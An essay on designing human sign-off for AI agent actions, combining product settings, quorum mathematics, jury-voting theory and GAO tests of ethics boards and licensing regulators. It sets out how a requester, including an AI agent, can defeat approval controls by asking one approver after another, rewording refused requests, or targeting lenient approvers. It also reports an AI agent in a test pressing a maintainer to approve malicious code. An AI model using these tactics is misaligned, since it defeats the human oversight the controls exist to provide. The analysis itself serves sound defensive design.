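# One approver or several: designing human sign-off for AI actions

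## The parts of an approval system

Human sign-off holds an action back until a person approves it. Banks use it for large transfers. One employee enters the transaction and another must approve it, a practice called maker-checker, dual control or the four-eyes principle. Software teams use it before new code reaches the servers that customers use. More recently, it has become a common safeguard for AI agents, programs in which a language model uses outside tools to take actions such as sending an email, deleting a file or paying an invoice. The agent handles routine steps alone and waits for a person's approval before consequential ones.

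An approval system is the set of rules for who approves an action, who chooses that person, and whether someone else can still approve it after one person refuses. The instruction "a human must approve this" leaves all three open. These rules determine how well human approval works as a control when a requester keeps asking. The requester is whoever wants the action to go ahead, whether an AI agent, an employee, or an attacker who has taken over an account. An approver is a person whose yes counts towards allowing the action, and the approver pool is everyone who may approve that kind of action.

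### One payment, from proposal to execution

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and the agent tries to pay an $80,000 invoice. The payments company Stripe sells a control for this situation, which its *Set up two-party approvals* describes. The agent uses an access key tagged as an agent's. When it tries to send the money, Stripe returns an error instead of making the payment and opens an approval request, to which the agent can attach a justification. The company's designated reviewers see the request in a web dashboard or phone app, and one of them approves or denies it. Stripe sends an approved payment automatically and discards a denied one. A request that nobody approves within 14 days expires. Outbound payments by agents require this approval by default, but the company can change or delete the rule.

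The agent's own software can impose the same wait. In the toolkit that OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* documents, a developer marks a tool as needing approval. The program then pauses before the tool runs, saves its state, and resumes from the same point when the decision arrives.

Each stage of this story depends on a choice someone made, perhaps by keeping a default. The five choices are who may approve, who picks the approver for a given request, how many approvals the action needs, what happens after a refusal, and exactly what the approval covers.

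### Who may approve, and who picks the approver

Stripe lets a company designate reviewers individually or by role, such as Administrator, Analyst or Support specialist. Designating a role can unintentionally create a large pool of reviewers. If sixty people hold the role, any of them can release the payment, but Stripe emails only the reviewers assigned individually. Administrators often add to the number of people who can release an action. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* covers the approval of deployments, which put new versions of software into live use. By default, GitHub lets administrators bypass the reviewers and force a deployment through.

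The pool limits who can approve a request, but someone or something must still match each request to an approver. In an open pool, the requester may ask any member, one after another. With an assigned panel, the system names the approvers for the request, and nobody else can approve it. Many products fall between the two. They notify the whole pool, and whoever answers first decides. Nobody picks the approver, but an employee who knows which colleague is easy-going can still message that colleague.

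A requester who cannot choose among the approvers may try to change the list. Microsoft's Azure Pipelines, a deployment tool, prevents one way of doing this by freezing the list of people who can review a request once the checks on it begin, according to Microsoft's *Define approvals and checks*. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, goes further in its quorum product. Under AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, an active approval team must approve any change to itself.

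### How many approvals

Under the any-single-approver rule, written 1-of-n for a pool of n people, the action goes ahead as soon as one member approves it. A quorum rule requires approval from at least k of the n people, and unanimity means k equals n.

Existing products offer these rules as standard settings. Microsoft's *Get started with approvals*, a guide to the workflow tool Power Automate, describes "First to respond", where the first answer decides the request, and "Everyone must approve", where a single rejection ends it. A third setting sends the request to the approvers one at a time in a fixed order. AWS limits its quorum product to a list of protected operations and doesn't allow sign-off by one person. AWS's *Create an approval team* requires at least three approvers and a threshold of at least two, and recommends setting the threshold below the full number. AWS's *How Multi-party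 approval works* gives an example with five approvers and a threshold of three. All five get an email, and the operation runs after the third approval, regardless of the other two approvers' views.

Product names can mislead readers about how many people review an action. Stripe's "two-party approval" needs only one approver, since the requester is the other party. In a bank's maker-checker procedure, the requester is also a person, so two people handle the transaction before money moves. When an AI agent makes the request, only one person does. Stripe even permits the rule on accounts with a single team member, provided that it applies to agent keys, because it treats the agent as an actor independent of the account's administrator.

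### Two meanings of "one approver"

"One approver" can mean one named person or anyone in a pool. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Dan Hill of Stripe describes a system with a named approver. A consumer's shopping agent submits a spend request, and that consumer must approve it before the agent receives a one-time card. GitHub's deployment reviews use a pool. A project can list up to six users or teams as "required reviewers", and only one of them needs to approve. Because the list can include teams, the pool can hold far more than six people.

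In Power Automate, one member's response counts for the whole group, according to Microsoft. An "everyone" rule assigned to two groups therefore needs approval from only one person in each, although the settings page appears to require approval from every member.

A single named approver and an open pool may perform about equally well against a requester who asks once and accepts the answer. The pool is weaker against a requester who persists. A requester whom the named approver has refused must change that person's mind, whereas one refused by a pool member can ask another. In an open pool of twenty, nineteen people can refuse the $80,000 payment for good reasons and the twentieth can still release it, so the control is only as strict as its least careful member. Adding a more careful approver does not help, because the requester can ask someone else, while each careless addition gives the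 requester another person who might approve. The pool has this weakness only if the requester is free to ask again after the first refusal.

### After a refusal

Under Power Automate's "First to respond", the first response completes the request, whether it is an approval or a rejection. Likewise, a GitHub workflow fails when a reviewer rejects a job, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*. In AWS's quorum, a rejection only withholds one approval, so the operation can still run when two of the five approvers object.

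Most of these rules settle only the current request. Unless another rule carries a refusal forward, the requester can submit the same payment as a new request tomorrow and perhaps reach a different reviewer. AI agents can do this with almost no effort. In OpenAI's toolkit, a refusal sends a message back to the model and the run continues. This lets the agent correct a mistake, but it also lets the agent reword the request and try again. The developer can choose a stricter setting that blocks the tool for the rest of the run.

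Deployment tools also differ in whether people may approve their own requests and in who can bypass a refusal. GitLab's *Deployment approvals* explains that in GitLab, a GitHub competitor, each project sets how many approvals it requires, and each person can give only one, even if they belong to several approving groups.

| Product | Approvals needed | Effect of a refusal | Approving one's own request | Way around the rule |
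|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | One designated reviewer | Discards the action | Not possible | Administrators can edit or delete the rule |
| GitHub | One of the listed users or teams | Fails the workflow | Possible unless the project blocks it | Administrators can bypass by default |
| GitLab | The number the project sets | Prevents the deployment | Off by default | An administrator can approve any deployment |
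| Azure Pipelines (Microsoft) | One member, where the approver is a group | Fails the stage | The project decides | Administrators of the resource can bypass, and a log names them |

### What the approval covers

Approval of the $80,000 payment might cover only that amount to that supplier, any payment to that supplier, or anything the agent does with the payment tool this afternoon. European Union law defines the scope narrowly when payers confirm their own electronic payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires that the payer see the amount and the payee, and that the authentication code be specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code, and each code works only once. For a batch of payments, the code is specific to the total and the named payees. Providers must also block access, at least temporarily, after no more than five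 consecutive failed attempts. A successor framework should apply from about the first half of 2028, according to Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026).

Even this regulation lets some approvals cover later payments. A payer must pass the full check to add a supplier to a list of trusted beneficiaries, but the provider may then waive that check for later payments to the same supplier. The approval to add the supplier therefore deserves the most scrutiny, even though it moves no money.

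OpenAI's agent toolkit includes an "always approve" option that keeps a tool approved until the run ends. If the tool sends payments, a person who chooses that option for an $80 invoice also approves any $80,000 invoice the tool pays later in that run. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe a milder case in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. A user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo for no more than $1,500, and the agent finds a fare of $847. They found no standard way to express, in a form a payment system could check, that "book the cheapest flight" has narrowed to "charge exactly $847". They recommend sending payments, deletions and other high-consequence actions back to the owner for fresh approval. Hill's one-time card partly solves the problem because the card itself can carry limits on amount, currency and merchant.

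### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

An approval system can fail in two ways. A wrong approval lets a harmful action go ahead, such as paying the $80,000 to a fraudster who imitated a supplier's invoice. A wrong refusal blocks a harmless, useful action, such as paying the same sum to a real supplier, who then stops deliveries because the money never arrived. Both errors depend on the final decision of the whole system. If one approver correctly refuses a fraudulent invoice but the requester finds a colleague who approves it, the system has still produced a wrong approval.

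Reducing one error usually increases the other, because approvers decide on incomplete evidence and the two sorts of request look alike. A fraudster's invoice typically gives new bank details, but so does the invoice of an honest supplier who has changed banks, so an approver who refuses every such invoice stops both. Requiring more approvals has a similar effect, because each one gives someone another chance to stop the request, legitimate or not. A playful Microsoft post about Flow, now Power Automate, uses the example of an office lunch. If anyone can approve the order, one person holds all the power, but if everyone must approve it, a colleague called Jeff can veto the sushi that the rest of the team wants.

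Better evidence can reduce both errors. Calling the supplier on a number already on file separates an honest invoice from a forged one, but it takes somebody's time. The number of blocked attacks alone is therefore a poor measure of an approval system, and Surapani and colleagues want evaluations to also report false denials, delay and the burden on approvers.

Errors can also occur when an approver doesn't respond, and designers can choose which kind. AWS ends an approval session after 24 hours and counts every missing answer as a rejection. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* likewise recommends that cybersecurity agents not run an action if its review times out. Both policies reduce wrong approvals but cause some wrong refusals, a sensible trade when the action is irreversible and the requester can wait a day.

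### Why organisations choose a single sign-off

The any-single-approver rule is weak, but it is popular for good reasons, including speed and availability. Microsoft's *Describe Power Automate use cases for approvals* recommends "First to respond" for time-sensitive decisions. A company that must stop a faulty release or pay a supplier before the bank closes cannot always gather three approvers in time. Broadcom's *Policy Approvers and Authorizers Best Practices*, a support note for a cloud-management product, suggests listing several people and letting any one of them approve, so that a change can still go ahead when someone is on leave.

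Requiring several approvers makes a quorum stronger, but if too few members respond, no request can be approved, and the organisation will be tempted to give people the power to bypass the quorum. AWS labels an approver inactive after two or more sessions without a response, and in March 2026 it added a way to send test requests to an approval team. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends running such a test every 90 days to check that members still respond.

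The remaining argument for a single approver is responsibility, since the record holds one name and that person knows no colleague will catch a mistake. This advantage depends on naming the approver, because in a pool of sixty nobody in particular is responsible for a request until somebody has answered it. Speed and availability come mostly from the pool, because a single named person goes on holiday and changes jobs. In GitLab, for example, if a project removes its sole approver, the rule still requires that person's approval until someone edits it. If the person's account no longer exists, GitLab reassigns the rule so that anyone with the Maintainer role or above can approve. This turns a named-approver rule into an any-single-approver rule, and only the audit log records the change.

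## How the number of approvals required changes the errors

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out the exact trade-off between wrong approvals and wrong refusals when firms choose investment projects. They assumed that every evaluator sometimes misjudges a project, and studied how those errors combine under different organisational structures. The same mathematics applies to the payments, deletions and deployments that an AI agent proposes.

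### Three ways to organise the same approvers

Suppose every request is either good or bad. An approver says yes to a good request with probability p₁ and to a bad one with probability p₂. Approvers have some judgement but make mistakes, so 0 < p₂ < p₁ < 1. An approver deciding alone wrongly refuses a fraction 1 − p₁ of the good requests and wrongly approves a fraction p₂ of the bad ones.

Now let n such people review a request, which goes ahead if at least k of them say yes. Its chance of going ahead is the probability of k or more yeses:

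h(p) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where j runs from k to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n. The formula gives the share of good requests that go ahead when p is p₁, and the share of bad requests that go ahead when p is p₂. Raising k lowers both shares. Adding people without raising k increases both, because more people can then give the required approvals.

Sah and Stiglitz compare three organisations. In a committee, all members review every request at the same time, and it is accepted if enough of them approve. In a hierarchy, a request starts at the bottom level and moves up only if each level approves it, and the top level must approve it too. In a polyarchy, their term for a decentralised organisation, a request goes first to a random member. If that member refuses, it goes to another who hasn't seen it, until somebody accepts it or everybody has refused.

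A hierarchy approves the same requests as a committee that must be unanimous, and a polyarchy approves the same requests as a committee that needs only one yes. The polyarchy therefore describes an open pool in which the requester keeps asking after each refusal. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) compare the hierarchy's screens to electrical components in series and the polyarchy's to components in parallel. If two people each independently approve a request with probability p, it passes the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is positive for both good and bad requests, so the polyarchy approves more of both.

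### Ten approvers who are right 95% of the time

The table applies the formula to several rules for a pool of ten approvers, each of whom approves 95% of good requests and 5% of bad ones. It assumes that a requester who can ask anyone in the pool will ask all ten if necessary.

| Rule | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One assigned approver | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of ten | 40.1% | Almost none |
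| Any two of ten | 8.6% | Almost none |
| Any three of ten | 1.2% | Almost none |
| An assigned pair, both of whom must agree | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Any two of an assigned three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All ten | Almost none | 40.1% |

When approval from any one of ten people is enough, a bad request gets through 40.1% of the time. Each approver stops a bad request 95% of the time, so the probability that all ten stop it is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%. The 40.1% that gets through is eight times the 5% that a single approver would let through alone.

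Requiring approval from any two of ten people lets through 8.6% of bad requests, compared with 5% for one assigned approver. The eight additional people raise the error rate more than the second required approval lowers it. If each person wrongly approves 5% of bad requests, a two-approval rule lets through more of them than a single assigned approver once the pool reaches eight people.

An assigned pair doesn't have this weakness, because a bad request gets through only if two particular people both wrongly approve it, which happens with probability 0.05², or 0.25%. But the pair would wrongly refuse 9.75% of honest invoices, almost double the rate for a single approver.

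Requiring two approvals from three assigned approvers cuts both wrong approvals and wrong refusals from 5% with a single approver to 0.7%, because one person's mistake is no longer enough to release a bad request or block a good one. Compared with requiring both of two approvers, it raises wrong approvals from 0.25% to 0.7% but cuts wrong refusals from 9.75% to 0.7%. Two of three is also the smallest arrangement that AWS permits in its quorum product. AWS's example, three of five, would reduce both errors to about 0.12% in this model.

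### Reviewing time and delay

A committee of ten needs ten reviews for every request, however trivial. Hierarchies and polyarchies review requests sequentially, so they can stop early. A hierarchy stops at the first refusal, so the expected number of reviews is (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p). A polyarchy stops at the first approval, so the expected number is [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]/p. With the ten approvers above, a good request takes about 8 reviews in a hierarchy and 1.05 in a polyarchy, while a bad request takes about 1.05 in a hierarchy and 8 in a polyarchy.

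Most requests in an ordinary workplace are good, so the any-single-approver rule needs barely more than one review per request, far fewer than ten. Sah and Stiglitz find that the more expensive each review is, the better both sequential forms do relative to a committee. Most of the saving disappears for bad requests, because a persistent requester takes up eight people's time and may still succeed.

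The organisations rank differently on delay. Sah and Stiglitz assume that each accepted project loses value in proportion to the length of the chain it passed through. A committee is the fastest, because its members review in parallel, and a hierarchy is the slowest. If a review takes an hour, a good request spends one hour in a committee of ten, ten hours in a ten-level hierarchy and, on average, about 63 minutes in a polyarchy.

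The committee loses its speed advantage if the members talk before they vote. If ten people each speak for five minutes, the discussion takes 50 minutes when they address the whole group and seven and a half hours when they explain themselves to each colleague separately. Products that email everyone at once and stop when they have enough approvals, as AWS's does, keep the committee's speed and can avoid some reviews.

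### Finding the best quorum

The best k depends on what the two errors cost. Let a fraction α of requests be good, let each good action bring a gain of z₁, and let each bad action cause a loss of z₂. A committee's reviewing cost is the same for every k, so the designer only has to maximise

h(p₁) − β h(p₂), where β = (1 − α)z₂ / (αz₁)

The number β is the expected loss from bad requests divided by the expected gain from good ones. If β equals 1, approving every request unread would break even.

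Raising the quorum from k to k + 1 affects only those requests that receive exactly k yeses, which the stricter rule refuses. The change is a mistake if the good requests in that group are worth more than the bad ones cost, which happens when

p₁ᵏ (1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≥ β p₂ᵏ (1 − p₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Write q for p₁/p₂ and r for (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂), and this becomes qᵏ rⁿ⁻ᵏ ≥ β. Comparing k with k − 1 in the same way gives the other half of the condition, so the best quorum satisfies

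qᵏ rⁿ⁻ᵏ ≥ β ≥ qᵏ⁻¹ rⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹

Each approval multiplies the odds that a request is good by q, which is above 1, and each refusal multiplies them by r, which is below 1. The left-hand side therefore combines the evidence from k approvals and n − k refusals. The best quorum is the smallest k for which this combined evidence justifies the action.

For approvers who are right 95% of the time, q is 19 and r is 1/19, so one refusal exactly cancels one approval. Suppose five of them review each request and one request in 1,000 is bad.

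| Loss from a bad action, as a multiple of the gain from a good one | Best quorum out of five |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.15 | 1 |
| About 0.15 to 53 (for example 10) | 2 |
| About 53 to 19,000 (for example 10,000) | 3 |
| About 19,000 to 6.9 million (for example 1,000,000) | 4 |
| Above about 6.9 million | 5 |

With five approvers, requiring unanimity is best only when a bad action does several million times more harm than a good one does good (bottom of the table). A single approval is enough only when a bad action is nearly harmless (top of the table). Between these extremes, the ratio of harm to benefit must grow 361-fold (19²) to justify requiring one more approval.

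The best quorum also depends on how accurate the approvers are. If the same five people were right only 80% of the time, the best quorums for the three example ratios would be 1, 4 and 5 instead of 2, 3 and 4. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that when the two error rates are equal, better approvers or a larger committee bring the best rule closer to a simple majority. With equal error rates, adding two members raises the best quorum by one, whatever the stakes.

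The formula also shows that a quorum that counts approvals and ignores refusals can allow an action that is probably harmful. If the first three people asked all approve, that is strong evidence that the request is good. If three people approve and seven refuse, refusals outnumber approvals by four, and the action is about 99% likely to be harmful even when only one request in 1,000 is bad. A rule that requires any three approvals from ten people allows the action in both cases. When the harm from a bad action is 10,000 times the gain from a good one and all ten people vote, the best quorum is six.

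### Whether another approver is worth the money

The cost of reviewing limits the number of approvers worth having. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if reviewing were free, an organisation could make its decisions as accurate as it liked by adding independent reviewers, as long as the required share of yes votes stayed between p₂ and p₁.

Suppose that a company gains $80 by paying an honest supplier on time and loses $80,000 by paying a fraudulent invoice, and that one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent. If the company paid all 1,000 without review, it would lose $80 overall. With one approver, it gains about $71,900 before staff costs. Adding a second approver leaves the gain at about $71,900, whether the company requires approval from both people or only one. Requiring both stops more fraud but blocks more honest invoices, and requiring only one does the reverse, so the added losses roughly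 cancel the savings.

With a third approver and a quorum of two, the gain rises to about $78,800. The extra $6,800 or so requires 2,000 more reviews, so it pays only if a review costs less than about $3.40. The company can get the same decisions more cheaply by calling the third person only when the first two disagree, which they do on fewer than one invoice in ten. That arrangement pays if a review costs less than about $6.20.

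### When one yes should be enough

The any-single-approver rule lets a request go ahead if one person approves it, even if everyone else refuses. It is the best quorum when q × rⁿ⁻¹ ≥ β ≥ rⁿ. Sah and Stiglitz describe two circumstances that move the best quorum toward this rule. In one, nearly all requests are good or the bad ones do little damage, so β is close to zero. In the other, approvers almost never approve bad requests but often refuse good ones.

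Approvers who confirm each invoice by telephone might fit the second description. They approve only after reaching the supplier, and half of their calls go unanswered. Suppose each approves half of the honest invoices and one in 10,000 of the fraudulent ones. A single assigned approver would block half of the honest invoices. If any one of ten may approve, 99.9% of honest invoices go through, but only 0.1% of fraudulent ones do, because each approver so rarely approves a fraud. If one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, requiring just one approval from the ten remains the best choice until a fraud costs about 9,800 times the gain from an honest payment.

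Markets benefit from the same arrangement, since an inventor turned away by one firm can try another. In their earlier paper, Sah and Stiglitz found that if good and bad projects are equally common and have equal stakes, a polyarchy of two earns more than a hierarchy of two whenever p₁ + p₂ is below 1. They thought the conditions that favour polyarchies were more plausible. But they were writing about economic systems, where a bad project usually costs what somebody invested in it. An AI agent that deletes a production database can do far more harm than the deletion could have done good, which makes β much larger.

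### What the model assumes

These results depend on three assumptions that often fail in real approval systems. The first is that all approvers are equally skilled, so the requester gains nothing by seeking out a careless one.

The second assumption is that approvers make errors independently, and the small percentages in the first table depend entirely on it. The assigned pair's 0.25% comes from multiplying 5% by 5%. A forgery that fools one approver is more likely than average to fool the next, so a real pair will usually have an error rate above 0.25%.

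The third is that the share of bad requests is fixed. Sah and Stiglitz observed in 1984 that inventors will tend to produce the kinds of project that an organisation is likely to accept. Attackers likewise have more reason to try a weak approval system than a strong one. If half of the requests were bad instead of one in 1,000, the best quorum out of five would be 3 for a loss ratio of 10, and 5 for loss ratios of 10,000 and 1,000,000. A company that chose its quorum when bad requests were rare would find it too low during an attack.

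In the model, each person's error rates also stay the same however many approvals are required. Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge that people may judge differently in different organisations, and remark that more important decisions need more approvals and give each person's view less weight. An approver who understands that their view counts for less may stop voting on the evidence alone.

### Unanimity and strategic voting

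If a panel of ten must be unanimous, a member who doubts a request can change the outcome only when the other nine approve, because any other refusal would block the request. The member should therefore vote as if the other nine had already approved. If each approver is right 95% of the time, nine approvals and one doubt multiply the odds that the request is good by 19⁸, or about 17 billion, so a member who trusts the others should approve despite the doubt.

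The other nine can reason the same way, and if they do, their approvals no longer mean that nine people found the request sound. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer built this reasoning into a model of juries in 1998, in which voting to convict corresponds to approving. Coughlan (2000) summarises their result in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*. When conviction requires a unanimous vote, honest voting is never a Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one juror could do better by changing strategy alone. In the equilibrium that does emerge, juries convict more innocent defendants and acquit more guilty ones than they would under many other voting rules.

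The effect is large for the ten approvers. If one request in 1,000 is bad and the loss from a bad action is 10,000 times the gain from a good one, then in equilibrium members who privately doubt a request approve it about 52% of the time. The panel then approves 0.23% of bad requests and refuses 21.5% of good ones. A quorum of six out of ten, whose members vote according to their own judgment, keeps both error rates below 0.01%.

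Six is also the quorum at which those members have no reason to vote dishonestly. Under a k-of-n rule, a member's vote matters only when exactly k − 1 of the others say yes. If the deciding member thinks the request is good, the total evidence is qᵏ rⁿ⁻ᵏ, and if not, it is qᵏ⁻¹ rⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹. These are the two sides of the condition for the best quorum, so when the designer has chosen k well, each member does best by voting honestly, provided the others do too. Members are tempted to vote against their own judgement when the rule is stricter or laxer than the stakes justify.

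If one request in 1,000 is bad, requiring both members of an assigned pair to approve is compatible with honest answers once the harm from a bad action is about 1,000 times the gain from a good one. If five approvers must all agree, the harm must be nearly 7 million times the gain. A rule that is too lax creates the opposite temptation. In an open pool, an approver's yes makes a difference only if everyone else would refuse, so a strategic approver should hesitate to approve a request that looks fine.

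Sah and Stiglitz considered strategic approvers ten years before Feddersen and Pesendorfer and reached a more reassuring conclusion. They showed that if approvers say yes to more than half of good requests and fewer than half of bad ones, following one's own judgement beats doing the opposite, whatever the others do. They left out the strategy of approving everything because an organisation would do better to shrink the committee than to keep a member who always votes the same way. But when approval must be unanimous, a doubtful member is tempted to approve regardless, and the organisation may not know which members are doing so.

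Coughlan defends unanimous juries by adding two features of real trials. One is the mistrial. A criminal jury generally has to be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, so a lone dissenter may cause a new trial but cannot set the defendant free. The other is discussion before the vote, which lets jurors learn what their colleagues noticed instead of inferring it from hypothetical votes. Coughlan finds that with either feature, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

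Approval systems only partly share these features. In Power Automate's "Everyone must approve" setting, a single rejection ends the request, as in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model. A requester who may resubmit gets something like a new trial after each refusal, but one unanimous approval settles the matter for good. An organisation can give its approvers somewhere to talk, but the voting rule affects whether they use it. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), Feddersen says that unanimity seems to promote discussion less well than some people had thought. Approvers who each tap a button in a phone app, without seeing one another's reasons, have no discussion at all.

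## Asking until someone says yes

Approver shopping means taking a request from approver to approver until enough of them say yes. An open pool lets the requester do this and take advantage of the less careful approvers. The system allows each of these requests, so the requester doesn't have to forge an approval or hack anything. Whoever finally approves may never learn that several colleagues refused.

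### How a requester shops

Suppose a fraudster has fooled a company's AI agent with an $80,000 invoice, and any one of ten employees can approve the payment. The agent can ask them in turn and stop at the first yes. Sah and Stiglitz modelled this arrangement and called it a polyarchy.

The AI can also ask all ten people at once. If a refusal only withholds that person's approval, this has the same chance of success as asking in turn. But it is faster, and it hides disagreement because all ten start reading before anyone has refused, so nobody can take an earlier refusal into account.

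Another method is to reword the request and submit it again, which can work even with a single named approver. If that person judged each version afresh, submitting ten versions would be as likely to get a yes as asking ten equally careful people once each. An approver who recognises the request will probably repeat the first answer, so rewording should work best on approvers too busy to remember it. The requester may also pressure the approver. In July 2026, an AI agent in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to approve malicious code, and the maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

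Requesters also learn which approvers are lenient, and so whom to ask first. Suppose one approver lets through half of all bad requests and the others let through 2%. A requester who tries two bad requests on each of them has a 75% chance of at least one yes from the lenient approver, but only a 4% chance from any given careful one.

### One careless approver among ten

The table shows how this careless approver affects a pool of ten, assuming the other nine each approve 2% of bad requests and everyone's errors are independent.

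| Who decides | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|
| One approver, chosen at random | 6.8% |
| Any one of ten, and the requester asks all of them if necessary | 58% |
| Any one of ten, and the requester asks only the careless one | 50% |
| Any two of ten, and the requester asks all of them if necessary | 9% |
| A pair chosen at random, both of whom must agree | 0.23% |

The 6.8% is the average of the ten error rates. A requester who can ask everybody fails only if all ten refuse, which happens with probability 0.98⁹ × 0.5, or 42%. The requester therefore succeeds 58% of the time, mostly because of the one careless approver. That figure would fall only to 50% if the nine careful approvers never made a mistake, but to 18% if the careless one became as careful as the rest. Extra training for the whole pool would be mostly wasted unless it made the careless approver more careful.

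The average error rate also understates the risk. If all ten approvers had the average rate of 6.8%, asking everyone would succeed 51% of the time instead of 58%. For any average, the chance that everyone refuses is highest when all the approvers are equally careful, so any difference among them helps the shopper.

The rule about the weakest approver holds exactly in a simpler case, where all ten people score a request identically but each has a personal pass mark. If one approval is enough, a request succeeds whenever it reaches the lowest of the ten marks. If k approvals are required, it must reach the k-th lowest mark. A two-approval rule protects the company from one careless approver but not from two. With the error rates in the table, replacing one of the nine careful people with a second careless one raises the error rate when any two of the ten can approve from 9% to 33%.

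### What happens as the pool grows

Pools of approvers tend to grow, because companies give approval rights to whole roles or teams and then hire more people. Even if every approver is equally careful and wrongly approves 5% of bad requests, a shopper's chance of success rises quickly with the number of people available to ask.

| Pool size | Any one approval | Any two approvals | Any three approvals |
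|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% | 7.5% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% | 46% |

With fifty approvers, a rule that requires two approvals lets through 72% of bad requests, even though each person stops 95% of them. The company would have to require six approvals to get below the 5% that one assigned approver lets through. A company that sets a threshold of two for a team of five can lose most of its protection if it keeps that threshold as the team grows.

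### A fictitious study and three ethics boards

In the United States, trials of experimental drugs and medical devices on people need approval from an institutional review board, a committee of at least five members that weighs the risks to participants. Some boards are private organisations that review other companies' research, so a company can choose which one to approach. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested the boards with a fictitious study. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that GAO investigators had invented a surgical device, a company to make it and a researcher with a counterfeit medical licence. They then approached three private boards, which they chose because the initial paperwork looked less burdensome than other boards'.

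Two of the boards asked for evidence that the investigators couldn't supply. One wanted the results of animal tests mentioned in the application, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. A member of the second board called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But the third board approved the study after minor edits and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". It had accepted a false claim that the federal regulator had already cleared the device, though a search of a public database would have shown the claim was false.

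The third board's vote was unanimous. A strict voting rule inside each board gives little protection if the applicant can choose among boards, because approval from any one of them is enough. When the investigators later telephoned the boards that had objected, someone at one of them asked whether another board had approved the study.

GAO also tested whether requesters would seek out an easy approver. It set up a fictitious review board with a mailbox for an address and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent the board its plans for a new site in a trial involving invasive surgery, and five more companies enquired. The investigators could also have used the board to approve their own fictitious study. The federal health department had listed the board in its public directory without checking the details. Kutz reports that three employees handled about 300 such registrations and 300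 other applications a month.

The three boards were picked for their light paperwork, so their decisions don't show what proportion of all boards would have approved the study. The total number of boards also matters, because a persistent applicant can keep trying new ones. GAO later counted about 2,300 boards in the United States and found that one of the agencies overseeing them aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year.

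### Licences for radioactive materials

GAO found a similar weakness in the licensing of radioactive materials. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues these licences in some states and lets the other states issue their own. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes how investigators created two companies that existed only on paper and sent nearly identical applications to the NRC and to one state. The NRC mailed a licence after about four weeks. The state's examiner said she would visit the company's office first, so the investigators, who had no office to show her, withdrew their application.

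The NRC responded by raising the minimum standard. It said any new applicant for these materials would receive a visit or have to come in for an interview (NRC, 2007). It also disputed how dangerous the materials were, comparing the radiation from a bomb made with them to that of a medical scan.

Eight years later GAO tried again with three fictitious companies, three regulators and three empty premises. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that two of the regulators refused to issue a licence. One couldn't verify the work history of the company's safety officer, and the other wanted to see the site equipped first. The third regulator's official also visited, but accepted the investigators' promises about what they would build and whom they would hire, and handed over the licence at the end of the visit. All three regulators carried out the required step, but the third did so without much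 scrutiny.

Past ratings would not have helped predict which regulator would be lenient. The one that granted the licence had satisfactory marks in every area of its latest performance review and used a longer, more detailed application form than the other two. One of the regulators that refused had recently been under special supervision because of problems with its licensing staff.

In a response on the NRC's blog, White (2016) pointed out that GAO had succeeded "in only one case". Two refusals out of three is a fair measure of how the regulators performed, but a real attacker would have needed only one licence. The tests differ from ordinary shopping for approval in that GAO used different company names for its applications, as NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* notes, and an attacker could do the same. A search for the applicant's name would therefore not have revealed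 a refusal elsewhere.

The investigators then used the licence, and an altered copy of it, to get two sellers to agree to sell. The two purchases together came to an amount that requires stricter security, although neither did alone. Stopping this would have required someone to add up the approvals. A list of refusals would not have helped, since neither seller refused. GAO recommended tracking these smaller quantities in the national database and requiring sellers to confirm a buyer's licence with the regulator.

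### Borrowers who try another bank

Loan applicants also shop around for approval, and economists have studied the effect for longer. Broecker (1990), in *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition*, modelled banks that each run an independent, imperfect test on applicants. With more banks, more applicants pass at least one test, and the average successful applicant is less creditworthy.

*The Winner's Curse in Banking* (Shaffer, 1997) extended the model and tested it on American data. In this version, rejected borrowers keep applying to banks at random until one accepts them or all have refused. If there are twenty banks and each judges 90% of applicants correctly, 88% of the bad borrowers end up with a loan. The pool of applicants still looking also gets worse with each round. In this example, each round divides the pool's ratio of good to bad borrowers by nine, because a bank rejects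 10% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones.

A newly opened bank should suffer most, since everyone the older banks have turned down can apply there. Shaffer examined about 475,000 quarterly records from American commercial banks between 1986 and 1995. In their third to sixth years, new banks wrote off loans at roughly double the rate of mature banks, and their losses remained noticeably higher until the ninth year. Their losses were lower than average in the first year, as one would expect if bad loans take time to fail. Inexperience could also explain the later losses, although Shaffer thinks this unlikely because regulators require new banks to hire experienced people for key positions.

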